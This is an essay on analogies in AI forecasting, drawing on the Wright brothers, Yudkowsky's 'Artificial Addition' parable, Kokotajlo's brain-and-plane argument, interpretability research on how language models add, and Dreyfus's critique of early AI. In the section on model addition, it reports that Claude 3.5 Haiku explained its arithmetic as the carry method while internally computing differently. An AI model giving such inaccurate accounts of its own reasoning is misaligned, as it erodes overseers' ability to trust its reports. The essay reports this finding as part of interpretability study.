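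The Wrights' success supports relying on careful experiment at least as strongly as it supports choosing principles over imitation. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms*, a self-described "pro-bird & pro-brain" essay, points out that they spent a lot of time studying birds. They balanced their aeroplane by twisting its wings, a method they took from birds. They did not start from a theory of why wings lift, which mathematicians were only beginning to work out in the same years, and relied instead on their own tables of measurements.

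A more basic complaint about the analogy is that flight has an obvious test. A reader of one of Yudkowsky's essays thought people should stop comparing AI with flight altogether, because anyone can see when something is flying but nobody can say clearly what the "I" in "AI" is. Whitby's remark that Turing's game gives no credit for partial success strengthens the complaint, since it rules out the best-known candidate for a test. But the complaint goes a little too far, because researchers can list tasks and count how many a machine can do, and even in flight the line was not perfectly sharp. Clément Ader's steam-powered machine hopped about 50 metres in 1890, and people have argued ever since about whether it flew. The complaint does weaken any forecast that expects a single moment when AI is achieved.

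### Fifty years away

In the summer of 1901, the Wrights' new glider produced about a third of the lift they expected, partly because engineers since the eighteenth century had used a value of 0.005 for *k*, a coefficient in the lift equation. That value overstates lift by half, and the brothers found the error within months. Wilbur had told his brother Orville that summer that men would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew two years later.

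Yudkowsky used Wilbur's remark in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), along with the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky was arguing against people who wanted to delay AI safety work until there was a clear sign that human-level AI was near. He thought no such sign would come, since even the people closest to an invention often think it is decades away just before it arrives.

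This use of the analogy depends only on the assumption that AI's remaining obstacles are as hard for people in the field to judge as the Wrights' were, not on any claim about how intelligence works. Two examples show that leading experts can be badly wrong, so "the experts say it is far off" is a poor reason to do nothing. But two examples are too few to establish how often experts are wrong, or in which direction.

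A reader of the essay explained why a forecaster can be surprised in this way without having made a mistake. Wilbur's remark may therefore have been unlucky rather than foolish. Someone who throws a twenty-sided die until it shows a one should expect to need twenty more throws, even just before the throw that succeeds. Likewise, if an invention has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, the average wait is fifty years, and a sensible forecaster will say "fifty years" every year until it arrives. Throughout that time, the chance that it arrives within the next two years is about 4 per cent.

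The examples also come from a biased sample, because Yudkowsky could only pick inventions that worked. A forecast made two years before an invention succeeds can be too early by at most two years, but it can be too late by any amount. Forecasts made shortly before famous inventions will therefore look mostly pessimistic. When the discussion site MetaFilter linked to the essay in October 2017, a reader objected that AI had had "the exact opposite problem" and had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Simon's failed prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years belongs in the sample as much as Wilbur's does. Yudkowsky's practical advice still holds when Simon's prediction is included, since unreliable forecasts are no reason to wait for a reliable one, but the examples no longer suggest that pessimism about AI is a sign that AI is close.

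### Yudkowsky against likeness

Yudkowsky drew a lesson in caution from the Wright brothers, but in 2008 he had attacked people who argued by analogy that a particular design would work. He wrote that planes would fly just as well if birds had never existed, because "they are not kept aloft by analogies".

*Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, which he published that June, compares such arguments with sympathetic magic, in which pouring water on the ground is supposed to bring rain. His example of a sound argument is a computer chip that adds. The chip works because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. Someone who had never heard of an abacus could follow the proof. If the chip makes 2 + 2 equal 5, the designer can look for the faulty step. Someone who builds a network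 because it resembles a brain has no such step to look for when it fails to think, because the resemblance never explained why it should think.

In *Failure by Analogy* (November 2008), he proposed testing an argument by asking how shocked one could justifiably be if its conclusion turned out to be false. Astronomers could justifiably be shocked if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, because they have confirmed the theory behind their prediction to many decimal places. Someone who argued that house prices would not fall next year because they had not fallen for twenty years could not. He then applied the test to estimates of computing power based on the brain. His example is an imaginary enthusiast who wants to buy a computer that matches the brain's 10^17 operations a second, and expects intelligence to emerge from it. The enthusiast cannot justify the number without mentioning brains,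 whereas the Wrights could have justified their wings without mentioning birds, by explaining that wings push air downwards.

He mainly objected to the claim that a neural network would be intelligent because it was massively parallel, "just like the human brain". He argued that the units in these networks resembled real neurons "the way that a ball bearing resembles a foot", and that earthworms have neurons too. The brain's abilities might also come entirely from the long selection that shaped it rather than from its being made of neurons, which may have been the only material evolution had. *Failure By Affective Analogy* adds that people promoted neural networks by praising them as decentralised, as though they would inherit the virtues of other decentralised things, such as democracies.

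Some readers called this a straw man and asked which researchers expected a vat of badly simulated neurons to become intelligent. Yudkowsky named one project, Artificial Development, which had raised millions of dollars in the early 2000s, and said the attitude had been common in the 1980s. He added that he had nothing but respect for people who used networks to solve specific problems or to understand real neurons. His critic accepted this. So the argument, as he defended it then, was a good one against a bad reason for expecting networks to think.

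Yudkowsky's argument was weaker as an attack on analogy in general. Hanson, who was defending his own use of past cases at the time, suggested that Yudkowsky was only telling people to prefer better analogies. Another reader recommended the work of the psychologist Dedre Gentner, which helps explain what makes an analogy better. She found that young children compare things by their visible properties, and that as they grow up they rely more on relations between parts, especially causal ones. Yellow glazing and gold share a visible property, but a gull's wing and an aeroplane's are worth comparing because they share a causal relation, in that both stay up by pushing air down.

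Yudkowsky also wrote that no law requires two things that share one property to share another. This is true, but an analogy can still be evidence. Several readers called analogies good generators of guesses. An inventor who sees that every bird has wings has a reason to try wings first, though not to risk his life on them untested. Yudkowsky allowed analogies this role in mathematics, where people can go on to prove what an analogy suggested. Engineers can do something similar by building the thing and testing it.

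Whole brain emulation, one approach to AI, seemed to escape his criticism. It would copy a particular person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy behaved like the original. A reader observed that a detailed enough simulation of a bird would fly in a simulated sky. Hanson agreed that this approach did not rely on vague analogies, because it would use the brain's own abilities directly. Yudkowsky said he would not advise anyone to invest in a flying machine that worked by emulating a bird. Hanson answered that if aeroplanes had been hard enough to design, people might well have flown by emulating birds first. Their real disagreement was over how hard it is to design a mind from scratch, which can't be determined from the example of aeroplanes.

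### A complicated brain as weak evidence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, used the aeroplane against people who were too doubtful about neural networks, whereas Yudkowsky had used it against people who were too hopeful. Kokotajlo's essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* sets two debates side by side, one about AI and one about flying machines in the late nineteenth century. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where he worked, published it in January 2021. In each debate, a character called "Shorty" expects success soon after machines match the animal on a few key variables, and "Longs" replies with a list of things the animal does that nobody understands.

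For flight, Shorty's key variable is the power an engine produces for its weight. Kokotajlo guessed that aeroplanes had arrived at about the time engines matched the muscles of birds, and then had an assistant collect figures for old engines. The resulting graph bore him out. There is a good physical reason for it. In level flight,

power needed = weight × speed ÷ (lift ÷ drag).

A crude wing has a low ratio of lift to drag, so it needs more power to carry the same weight at the same speed. An aircraft with ten times the power for its weight can fly with a tenth of the ratio, which makes a workable design much easier to find. Kokotajlo argued that computing power helps AI in a similar way. A bigger engine or computer increases the number of designs that work, although a bigger engine would not have made Leonardo's flying machine fly, and a bigger computer will not fix a bad program.

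He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not which decade it arrived in. The example of Samuel Langley, the Wrights' nearest rival, supports both claims. Langley's engine had nearly four times as much power for its weight as theirs, but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac on 8 December 1903, nine days before they flew. Power alone was not enough, but two teams with enough power tried to fly within days of each other.

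The essay's main argument is about Longs's list. Kokotajlo argued that human brains would look the same even if transformative AI were fairly easy to build and took only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain. A brain that large would use about 200 watts, nearly tripling the energy a resting person needs, and would not fit through the birth canal. It would also mean a much longer childhood, which would give predators more chances. Evolution therefore favoured small brains that did more with clever special-purpose parts, and it could find those parts because it tested so many individuals over so many generations. Some of the brain's complexity may exist to make people want what evolution rewards, such as children, rather than to make them intelligent.

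If people would find the brain complicated, efficient and mysterious whether AI is easy or hard, then finding it so is hardly evidence either way. This argument counts against pessimists about AI. Shulman and Bostrom's point that every civilisation will find intelligence in its own past has the same form but counts against optimists.

*Why Brains Beat AI* makes the kind of argument Kokotajlo objected to. It suggests that AI may fall short because brains probably have thousands of mechanisms that AI lacks, constantly rewire themselves and learn from other people. By Kokotajlo's standard, the argument would also have to show that AI can't do without a given feature, and that researchers won't find a way to supply it soon after their networks are big enough. A sceptic in 1900 could have listed birds' ability to soar, flap their wings and take off from rough ground, but aeroplanes needed none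 of these.

Kokotajlo wrote out a better version of his opponents' case, based on how much data a machine needs. People learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. Call-centre work supplies plenty of examples, but running a company or leading an army does not, and a machine that learned slowly would make serious mistakes while conditions changed. If researchers have failed for decades to make small networks learn efficiently, and larger networks are only slowly becoming more efficient, the problem might last for decades more. Kokotajlo thought this a good argument but was not persuaded, partly because he suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about energy efficiency or the control of aircraft.

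Kokotajlo called the aeroplane only "weak evidence" that AI would arrive soon after computers matched the brain, and wanted someone to study other inventions with a model in nature. One reader suggested nuclear fusion, which is modelled on the Sun. Decades ago, an optimist could have named temperature and pressure as the key variables and expected power stations within a few years of reaching the required levels. Another reader noted that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence apparently evolved once, so flight may simply be an easier problem. Both objections weaken Kokotajlo's hope for an early date, which depends on flight being typical. They don't affect his argument against the lists, which makes no such assumption.

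He also admitted that he had not explained why size and training time should be the key variables for AI. The equation for power explains why the key variables in flight matter, but for AI he had only the observation that bigger networks work better, and no equation for calculating how big a network needs to be.

### After the networks worked

Large neural networks have since done what the enthusiasts Yudkowsky criticized hoped they would, and a later reader of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* quoted its attack on them with the comment "This has aged poorly". His defenders answer that he had only rejected the inference that a network would be intelligent because it resembled a brain. That inference was bad, since the networks of 2008 resembled brains about as much as today's do and could not hold a conversation, so resemblance can't explain the difference. Their successors had far more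 computing power and data, better designs, and a training task, predicting text, that rewards knowledge of almost everything people write about.

But Yudkowsky made stronger claims than his defenders admit. He wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think was like building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would walk, unless the network was as similar to human brains as they are to each other. The networks that succeeded are far less similar to brains than that. He also wrote that nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without referring to brains, how the algorithm would produce intelligence. A reader asked at the time whether anyone working on AI could pass this test. The people who built the language models could explain how training reduces a network's errors, but they could not have worked out its abilities in advance, and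 often discovered them by trying the finished model. Other inventors have succeeded with less understanding of their inventions, such as the Montgolfier brothers, who built a working balloon while believing that smoke lifted it.

The brain analogy supports the readers who called analogies a source of guesses. Trying simple connected units because brains are made of them was a good guess, although the analogy was poor proof that they would work.

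The evidence also favours Kokotajlo's argument about lists. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which is more than a thousand times as much language as a child has heard by the age of thirteen. Networks still need a great deal of data, and the connections in most of them stop changing once training ends, yet they can now do a great deal of skilled mental work. The evidence fits his tentative support for Shorty fairly well. In the early 2020s developers began to train single models with more operations than, by Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs while growing up, and the first widely capable models appeared at about the same time. The match is loose, since the estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction, and the networks still had far fewer connections than a brain.

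Hayes, Ford and Whitby were right that a machine could do without most of the brain's machinery, but wrong that a theory of intelligence would have to come first. Developers relied instead on measurements, which resembled the Wrights' wind-tunnel tables. They trained small networks, measured their errors, and could then predict fairly well how much better a larger network would be at guessing the next word. They were much worse at predicting what it could do with that skill.

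Whitby expected that machines would probably never pass Turing's test, and Hayes and Ford thought that machines might never manage human conversation. Conversation has instead become one of the things machines do best, and they learned it by imitation. A language model's training consists largely of copying what people write, though the model does not copy how the brain works. Flight offers no precedent for this, because a bird leaves no record of its flying that a machine could learn from, but people had written down an enormous amount of their thinking before anyone tried to build a machine that could learn from it.

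## The parable of artificial addition

Yudkowsky made up his own analogy in 2007, a year before he attacked analogies with birds and brains. *Artificial Addition* describes a world whose people can count and add sheep by instinct but don't know how they do it and have no theory of arithmetic. Experts type a huge list of facts into their pocket calculators, such as that seven plus six equals thirteen, for numbers up to a hundred. If someone enters two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator shows "Error: Outrange".

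Many philosophers in this world think calculators only simulate addition. Engineers have built narrow "Artificial Arithmeticians" that work on numbers between twenty and thirty, but nobody has built an "Artificial General Arithmetician". Progress on numbers around two hundred has been so slow that the best experts expect a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old to be at least a century away.

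These people lack only the method of adding in columns that children learn at school. The experts' estimate measures how slowly people progress when they keep extending the wrong method. Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers were in much the same position.

### A table and a rule

A table of sums for the numbers 0 to 99 needs

100 × 100 = 10,000 entries.

It has no entry for 200 + 200. To cover numbers up to 999, the experts would have to type in a million entries, and each additional digit multiplies that number by a hundred.

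The school method can add numbers of any length using only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule. The rule is to add each column from the right, write down the last digit of the result, and carry any 1 into the next column. For 200 + 200, the columns give 0, 0 and 4, so the answer is 400. For 278 + 345, the first column is 8 + 5 = 13, which gives 3 and carries 1. The second is 7 + 4 + 1 = 12, which gives 2 and carries 1. The third is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 623.

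The rule works because digits show how a number is built. The calculators in the parable treat "twenty-seven" as a label with no parts, so they can only look it up. Yudkowsky pointed out that a real processor can add large numbers because it stores each one as an ordered structure of 32 bits. A table of every possible sum of two such numbers would have 2^64 entries, or about 18 billion billion. The processor can instead use 32 copies of a small circuit that adds two bits and a carry, which has only eight possible inputs. One reader suggested an even simpler system that needs no table. People write numbers as strokes, and four strokes next to three strokes make seven.

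### The proposals it mocks

Everyone in the parable has a theory about how to get machines to add, or why they never will. Most of the theories correspond to something people said about AI.

| In the parable | In AI |
|---|---|
| Experts should type in enough facts to cover common sense | Cyc |
| A machine should learn how numbers are related by observing sets of apples, as children do | Turing's child machine and its successors |
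| A machine should learn to read, then collect sums from the Web | Programs that extract knowledge from text |
| Engineers should copy nature and evolve an arithmetician | Evolutionary programming |
| Arithmetic should emerge from the bottom up | Research on emergence and complex systems |
| Calculators need as much computing power as a brain, which they will have early on 27 April 2031 | Forecasts from the brain's computing power |
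| Researchers should scan a brain and simulate the circuits that add | Whole brain emulation |
| Engineers should train a neural network, and need never understand how it adds | Connectionism, the neural-network approach |
| Gödel's theorem shows that no formal system can capture arithmetic, so brains must use quantum physics | The physicist Roger Penrose's argument about the mind |
| A "Chinese Calculator" would follow rules for number words without really adding | Searle's argument that programs understand nothing |

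Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about numbers. Penrose inferred that mathematicians can see truths that no program could reach. The parable's version of this argument is funny because nobody needs those unprovable statements to add two and two. That is a fair reply to anyone who cites the theorem to argue that machines can't do ordinary mental work, but it does not address Penrose's narrower claim about mathematical insight.

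Some of the other proposals would work even in the parable's world. For example, an accurate copy of a brain that can add could also add. A year later, in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (December 2008), Yudkowsky conceded that copying the brain and repeating evolution would both eventually work for AI, though repeating evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He called the belief that people can build AI without understanding intelligence "not necessarily false", and objected mainly to the habits of thought it encouraged.

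### Two morals and an assumption

One of the two morals Yudkowsky drew is the danger of believing things "you can't regenerate from your own knowledge". The calculators reproduce sums that somebody else worked out, much as a student may repeat that light is waves without being able to say why anyone thinks so.

The other moral, the danger of trying to "dance around basic confusions", bears more directly on estimates. People who call arithmetic "emergent" or "unknowable" mistake their own ignorance for a property of arithmetic and avoid admitting that they lack an insight they could have. If one missing insight is the only obstacle, neither the experts' estimate of a century nor the enthusiast's date of 2031 has any basis, because nobody can predict when the insight will come. The parable is therefore as much an argument against confident pessimism as against confident optimism.

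The parable works because the reader already knows that addition has a short, general rule. Applying it to AI requires assuming that intelligence has such a rule too. The parable can't support that assumption, because Yudkowsky chose addition, which is known to have one.

Minsky had rejected the assumption in *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy* (1991), where he blamed scientific education for teaching people to expect a simple, compact explanation of everything, including intelligence. He thought the search for "unified theories" had done much to hold AI back, and wrote that "There is no one best way to represent knowledge". He also thought purely numerical networks were inherently poor at reasoning, a claim that has held up less well.

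Yudkowsky's own earlier theory also looks little like a carry rule. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the mind as a complicated system of specialised, interdependent processes on five levels, from code and the senses up to concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The parable and the paper are compatible if a few principles explain why the parts fit together as they do, but the parable makes building a mind look like a much smaller job than the paper does.

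When Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008, Hanson again objected that some systems "can just be a mass of details". Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from how soon people can find them. He was right to separate the two, but a forecaster needs to answer both.

### The burglar alarm

The best evidence for the assumption in *Artificial Addition* comes from real AI research. When a burglar alarm goes off, its owner reasonably suspects a burglar. If the owner then hears of a small earthquake nearby, a burglar becomes much less likely. Ordinary logic can't represent this, because in it, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion that already follows. Researchers invented dozens of "non-monotonic" logics, with special rules for withdrawing conclusions, and kept having to patch them.

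The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced the patches with Bayesian networks. In such a network, arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in a thousand, independently, and that the alarm sounds whenever either happens and at no other time. If it sounds, the chance of a burglary is

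0.001 / (0.001 + 0.001 − 0.000001) ≈ 50 per cent.

If there was also an earthquake, the alarm would have sounded anyway, so it is no longer evidence of a burglary. The chance of a burglary falls back to 0.1 per cent without anyone having to write a special rule about earthquakes.

Bayesian networks also save space in much the same way as the carry rule. A full table of probabilities for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts has 2^30 entries, about a billion. If each fact has at most three direct causes, a network needs no more than 30 × 2^3 = 240 numbers.

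This is a good example of a field that struggled with special cases until someone found the right idea. But Pearl's idea explains one kind of reasoning, and it is a much larger claim that a single idea could explain intelligence as a whole. Pearl's idea also left some questions about causation open. A reader of the parable described an assassin who poisons a king's coffee and a bodyguard who responds by adding an antidote. Either substance alone is fatal, but together they are harmless. One definition of causation based on these networks holds the bodyguard's action fixed, so it implies that the assassin caused the king to survive. Yudkowsky answered that without the poison the bodyguard would not have added the antidote. That is the right way to calculate what would have happened, but it does not fix the definition, and the reader was right that there was more to discover.

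### The case against the parable

One early critic objected that intelligence, unlike addition, can't be meaningfully defined or measured. He wrote that the physicist Richard Feynman had a measured IQ of only 120, and that a famous study of gifted children had turned away two future Nobel laureates. Another reader replied that the lack of a definition so far doesn't show that intelligence can't be defined, since the people in the parable could have said the same about addition. That is a fair answer, but a third reader compared intelligence to the size of a tree, which may mean its height, mass or trunk width. If intelligence is a collection of abilities in this way, there may be no single rule to find.

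In the comments on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a critic asked why the same argument would not show that people must understand consciousness before they can build AI. Consciousness is also mysterious, and it accompanies every intelligence we know of. Yudkowsky answered that the demand would be legitimate for someone trying to build an artificial consciousness. But the critic had found a real weakness in the parable. Its lesson is that researchers should solve the mystery that blocks them, but it gives them no way to identify that mystery or to tell whether they can build the machine without solving it.

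Yudkowsky compared building AI without understanding to shooting blindfolded at a distant target. A reader pointed out that a random shot is still more likely to hit than no shot. Another thought the best option was to shoot systematically, which would take far too many bullets. Training a neural network differs from both, because after each attempt the training program calculates the error and which way to change each of the network's numbers to reduce it. This is like telling the blindfolded shooter after every shot how far it missed and in which direction. With that feedback, the shooter can improve a great deal without seeing the target.

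Large language models made the objections much stronger. *The world where LLMs are possible*, a LessWrong post from July 2023, points out that three of the mocked proposals together describe fairly well how these models succeeded: storing enough common-sense facts, learning how things are related, and reading the Web. Its author admired the parable but thought it had "aged not so well", and tried to work out where the reasoning went wrong.

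The post answers that language and induction, the ability to get a rule from examples, are parts of intelligence but not of arithmetic. Teaching a machine English and having it read millions of sums is an absurd way to make it add, because language is much more complicated than addition. But an intelligent machine has to master language and induction anyway, and people have written down much of what they know, so teaching it language and having it read is a fairly direct route to intelligence.

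The author suspected that Yudkowsky had thought the abilities people call intelligence follow from a simpler core principle, perhaps in the mathematics of Bayesian reasoning. If that view were correct, the metaphor would have been exactly right, and the author said it might still be. The success of language models shows that people could reach a great deal of intelligence without first finding such a principle, but it doesn't rule out that one exists.

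### What its defenders can save

The parable's defenders can argue that building a machine is different from understanding it. Anthropic's March 2025 post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The neural-network enthusiast in the parable promises a machine very much like this. If Yudkowsky's point was that such a machine would leave its makers as confused as before, he was largely right.

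Another defence of Yudkowsky is that he had warned that ignorance makes the work laborious. A commenter on LessWrong argued that the training procedure, which understands nothing, does most of the building and needs enormous amounts of data and computing power. This fits Yudkowsky's remark in 2008 that without insight everything becomes "difficult and tedious and annoying". A reader of the original parable gave a different reason to want understanding, comparing AI to the apple on the head of William Tell's son, where a near miss could be very unfortunate. By that reasoning, building AI without understanding it may be reckless even if it succeeds.

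But the parable also made a wrong prediction, that "somehow the clever ideas never work" and "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." When LessWrong reran *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* some years later, well before ChatGPT, a commenter replied that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that nobody understood and that outperformed other methods. In 2021 another reader thought that the people the parable mocks looked likely to be vindicated, and asked who they were. The answer was Moravec and Shane Legg, who had held such views before he helped found the AI company DeepMind.

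The parable has aged better as a warning to pessimists. One of its characters concludes that arithmetic is "just too hard for humans to solve", but this doesn't follow from the character's confusion. People can make the same mistake about AI, whether an insight or a very large training run eventually gets past the confusion.

Yudkowsky's view of neural networks changed in stages. In November 2008 he called himself "no fan of neurons" and complained that people had marketed networks as a revolutionary idea for thirty years without producing real AI. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, passed on a milder summary of that month's essay, that logic and networks are just two of many designs. In *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, a March 2023 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected the approach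 to go, and that one should say "oops" in such a case. In a TED talk the same year he called the systems "giant, inscrutable matrices" and guessed that smarter-than-human AI was up to two breakthroughs away, each about as big as the transformer.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that he mainly thought neural networks would be unsafe and was wrong only about the timing. He wrote in 2008 that networks were opaque and did not suit the kind of safe AI he wanted. A critic answered that preferring a safer method doesn't help if no other method could have worked. Yudkowsky seems to have doubted both the safety and the capability of networks, and by his own account he underestimated what they could do.

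### How language models add

Language models also allow a literal test of the parable, because they learned to add largely from text. If Yudkowsky's picture was right, they should retrieve stored sums as the parable's calculators do.

One of his early readers had a theoretical reason to expect this. According to the learning theory of the time, a system can generalise only if it is fairly simple, so the reader wondered how a brain with so many adjustable connections could do more than memorise. A small experiment that Neel Nanda and colleagues published in 2023 suggests an answer. They trained a network to add on a clock face with 113 hours, but showed it only 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the network got those sums right and nearly all the others wrong, as a lookup table would. After much more training, it got nearly all the sums right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding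 in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotating around several circles at once.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something similar in three general-purpose language models. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the same table the imaginary experts would have to type in. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98 per cent. The models represented each number by its position along a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which together form a kind of helix.

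To add 36 and 59 on the circle of 100, where each unit is 3.6 degrees, the angles are

129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, which is the position of 95.

Neighbouring numbers are so close together on this circle that a small error would give 94 or 96 instead of 95. The circle of 10 corrects this by giving the last digit. On that circle, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of every number that ends in 5.

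Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that GPT-J uses these positions. They gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal record of that number with a nine-component reconstruction of the right number's record, made from the helix. This restored 7.21 points of the correct answer's score, compared with 8.34 when they copied over the full record and 3.09 when they used a reconstruction from ordinary powers of the number.

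Anthropic's researchers found a related method in one of its own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one set of internal steps estimates that the answer is near 92, while another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. The second set uses a memorised table, but only for single digits, like the one children learn. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had apparently learned to describe addition from people's explanations, but to do it another way. In this case the model was in the position of the parable's philosophers, who could add without knowing how. A reader of *Artificial Addition* had wondered whether an AI might one day be in that position.

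The models also use addition to answer questions that aren't posed as arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer, for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers inserted the model's internal result for 6 + 8 into a question about months, it tended to answer "February". A model that relied on a table of facts about months could not do this. When the model named the wrong month, it had often found the right sum but converted it incorrectly.

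None of this means that the models discovered the carry rule. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues against speaking of "the" addition circuit, because it consists of several parallel calculations that give a definite answer only in combination. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks can learn to add short numbers by different strategies, depending partly on the details of training. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) did find a trace of the school method. When models add several numbers, their internal states cluster by the digit they are about to write, and within each cluster by the carry from the column to the right. But in *Shattered Compositionality*'s (2026) experiments, networks learned the columns in the opposite order to the one people use, and making one network ten times larger did not change this.

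The carry rule still has an advantage with long numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their sums fit ordinary addition, but they fit "quus" equally well, a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. So the sums don't determine whether 68 + 57 should be 125 or 5. Similarly, the table for 0 to 99 fits infinitely many rules that give different answers for 200 + 200.

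The puzzle applies to people as much as to machines, so by itself it can't show that machines have failed to learn the rule. The experiment by Barman and colleagues is better evidence. They trained models on sums up to a certain length, and the models' accuracy was nearly perfect up to that length but collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but none prevented the collapse. A person who knows the carry rule makes more mistakes on longer sums but doesn't suddenly lose the ability to add.

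These models had therefore learned more than a table of sums but had not fully learned the rule, a possibility that the parable leaves out. A network can work out sums it has never seen and still fail beyond some range, where it gives a wrong answer instead of the calculator's "Error: Outrange". A language model with access to a computer can avoid the problem by writing a short program, so that the processor does the carrying.

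## Alchemy, tree-climbing and epicycles

The experts in Yudkowsky's parable made slow but real progress with a method that could never have led to general arithmetic. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had accused real AI researchers of much the same thing. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, recruited Dreyfus to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI work through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. The resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared that work to alchemy and to climbing a tree to reach the moon.

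Both comparisons are objections to using progress as evidence of how close human-level AI is. Researchers can use their rate of progress to estimate how long the remaining work will take only if their approach leads to that goal.

### A man in a tree

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a 1963 anthology of AI research, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Early in his paper, Dreyfus wrote that by this standard, the first man to climb a tree had made "tangible progress toward flight to the moon". In later retellings, the man is often a monkey. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation whom Dreyfus quotes, had made the same point in 1960 without the analogy. He argued that translation researchers had quickly solved a great many problems and thought they were nearly finished, but that these were the simplest ones.

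Dreyfus discussed the alchemists at the end of the paper. They had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this success encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. They failed because chemical reactions cannot change one metal into another. Dreyfus added that people eventually made gold from lead, but only after giving up alchemy and learning to work on the atomic nucleus.

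Feigenbaum and Feldman had written that nobody had produced any evidence, argument or proof of an insurmountable hurdle between their programs and human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote the passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist's case for continuing to look for the philosopher's stone. The parody is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of an impossibility proof as encouragement, but to show that AI was like alchemy, he needed evidence about AI.

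### Signs of stagnation

Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and later disappointment in four parts of the field.

| Area | What had worked | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Games | In 1956 a program at Los Alamos could beat a beginner at chess on a reduced board | In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves |
| Problem solving | In 1957 a program proved 38 of 52 theorems from a treatise on logic | In 1962 Newell wrote that most problems in organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved |
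| Translation | By 1954 a computer could look up words in a mechanical dictionary | After $16 million of government research, computers still could not choose the right meaning from context |
| Pattern recognition | Programs learned to recognise hand-printed letters | A machine to read whole printed pages, promised in 1957 for about 1959, was not in sight in 1963 |

Dreyfus also enjoyed checking other people's claims. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in the field, had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that Pappus had announced it in about AD 300.

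This pattern could mean that AI research was taking the wrong approach, or only that it needed more time. Dreyfus argued that the approach was wrong because people do things that, he thought, digital computers cannot. A chess player considers fewer than a hundred positions before making a move. The player notices that a rook looks undefended and "zeroes in" on it, without first checking every piece in turn. Someone betting on a horse can take account of an unexpected fact, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A computer would have to work through an endless list of such possibilities, or leave some out and occasionally miss the one that mattered. In language, the meaning of each word depends on the words around it, whose meanings also depend on context. Dreyfus thought a computer would never escape this circle, because it needs every item to be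 definite before it can begin.

He concluded that digital computers could not handle everyday language or recognize varied patterns at all, and could handle chess and difficult mathematics only to a small extent. He wrote that the limit of what they could do was near, and that researchers could do "nothing directly" towards intelligent machines until somebody invented a different kind of computer.

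### Papert's answer

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI with Minsky at MIT, where Dreyfus taught, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert denied that the field had stagnated. Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from an anthology of the earliest work, so naturally he saw early successes and nothing after them. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". While Dreyfus had a follow-up paper in press, Papert arranged for him to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, which beat him easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the present, not predicting. That is a fair reading of his sentence, but he had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that the boundary was near, and that evidence was out of date after about two years.

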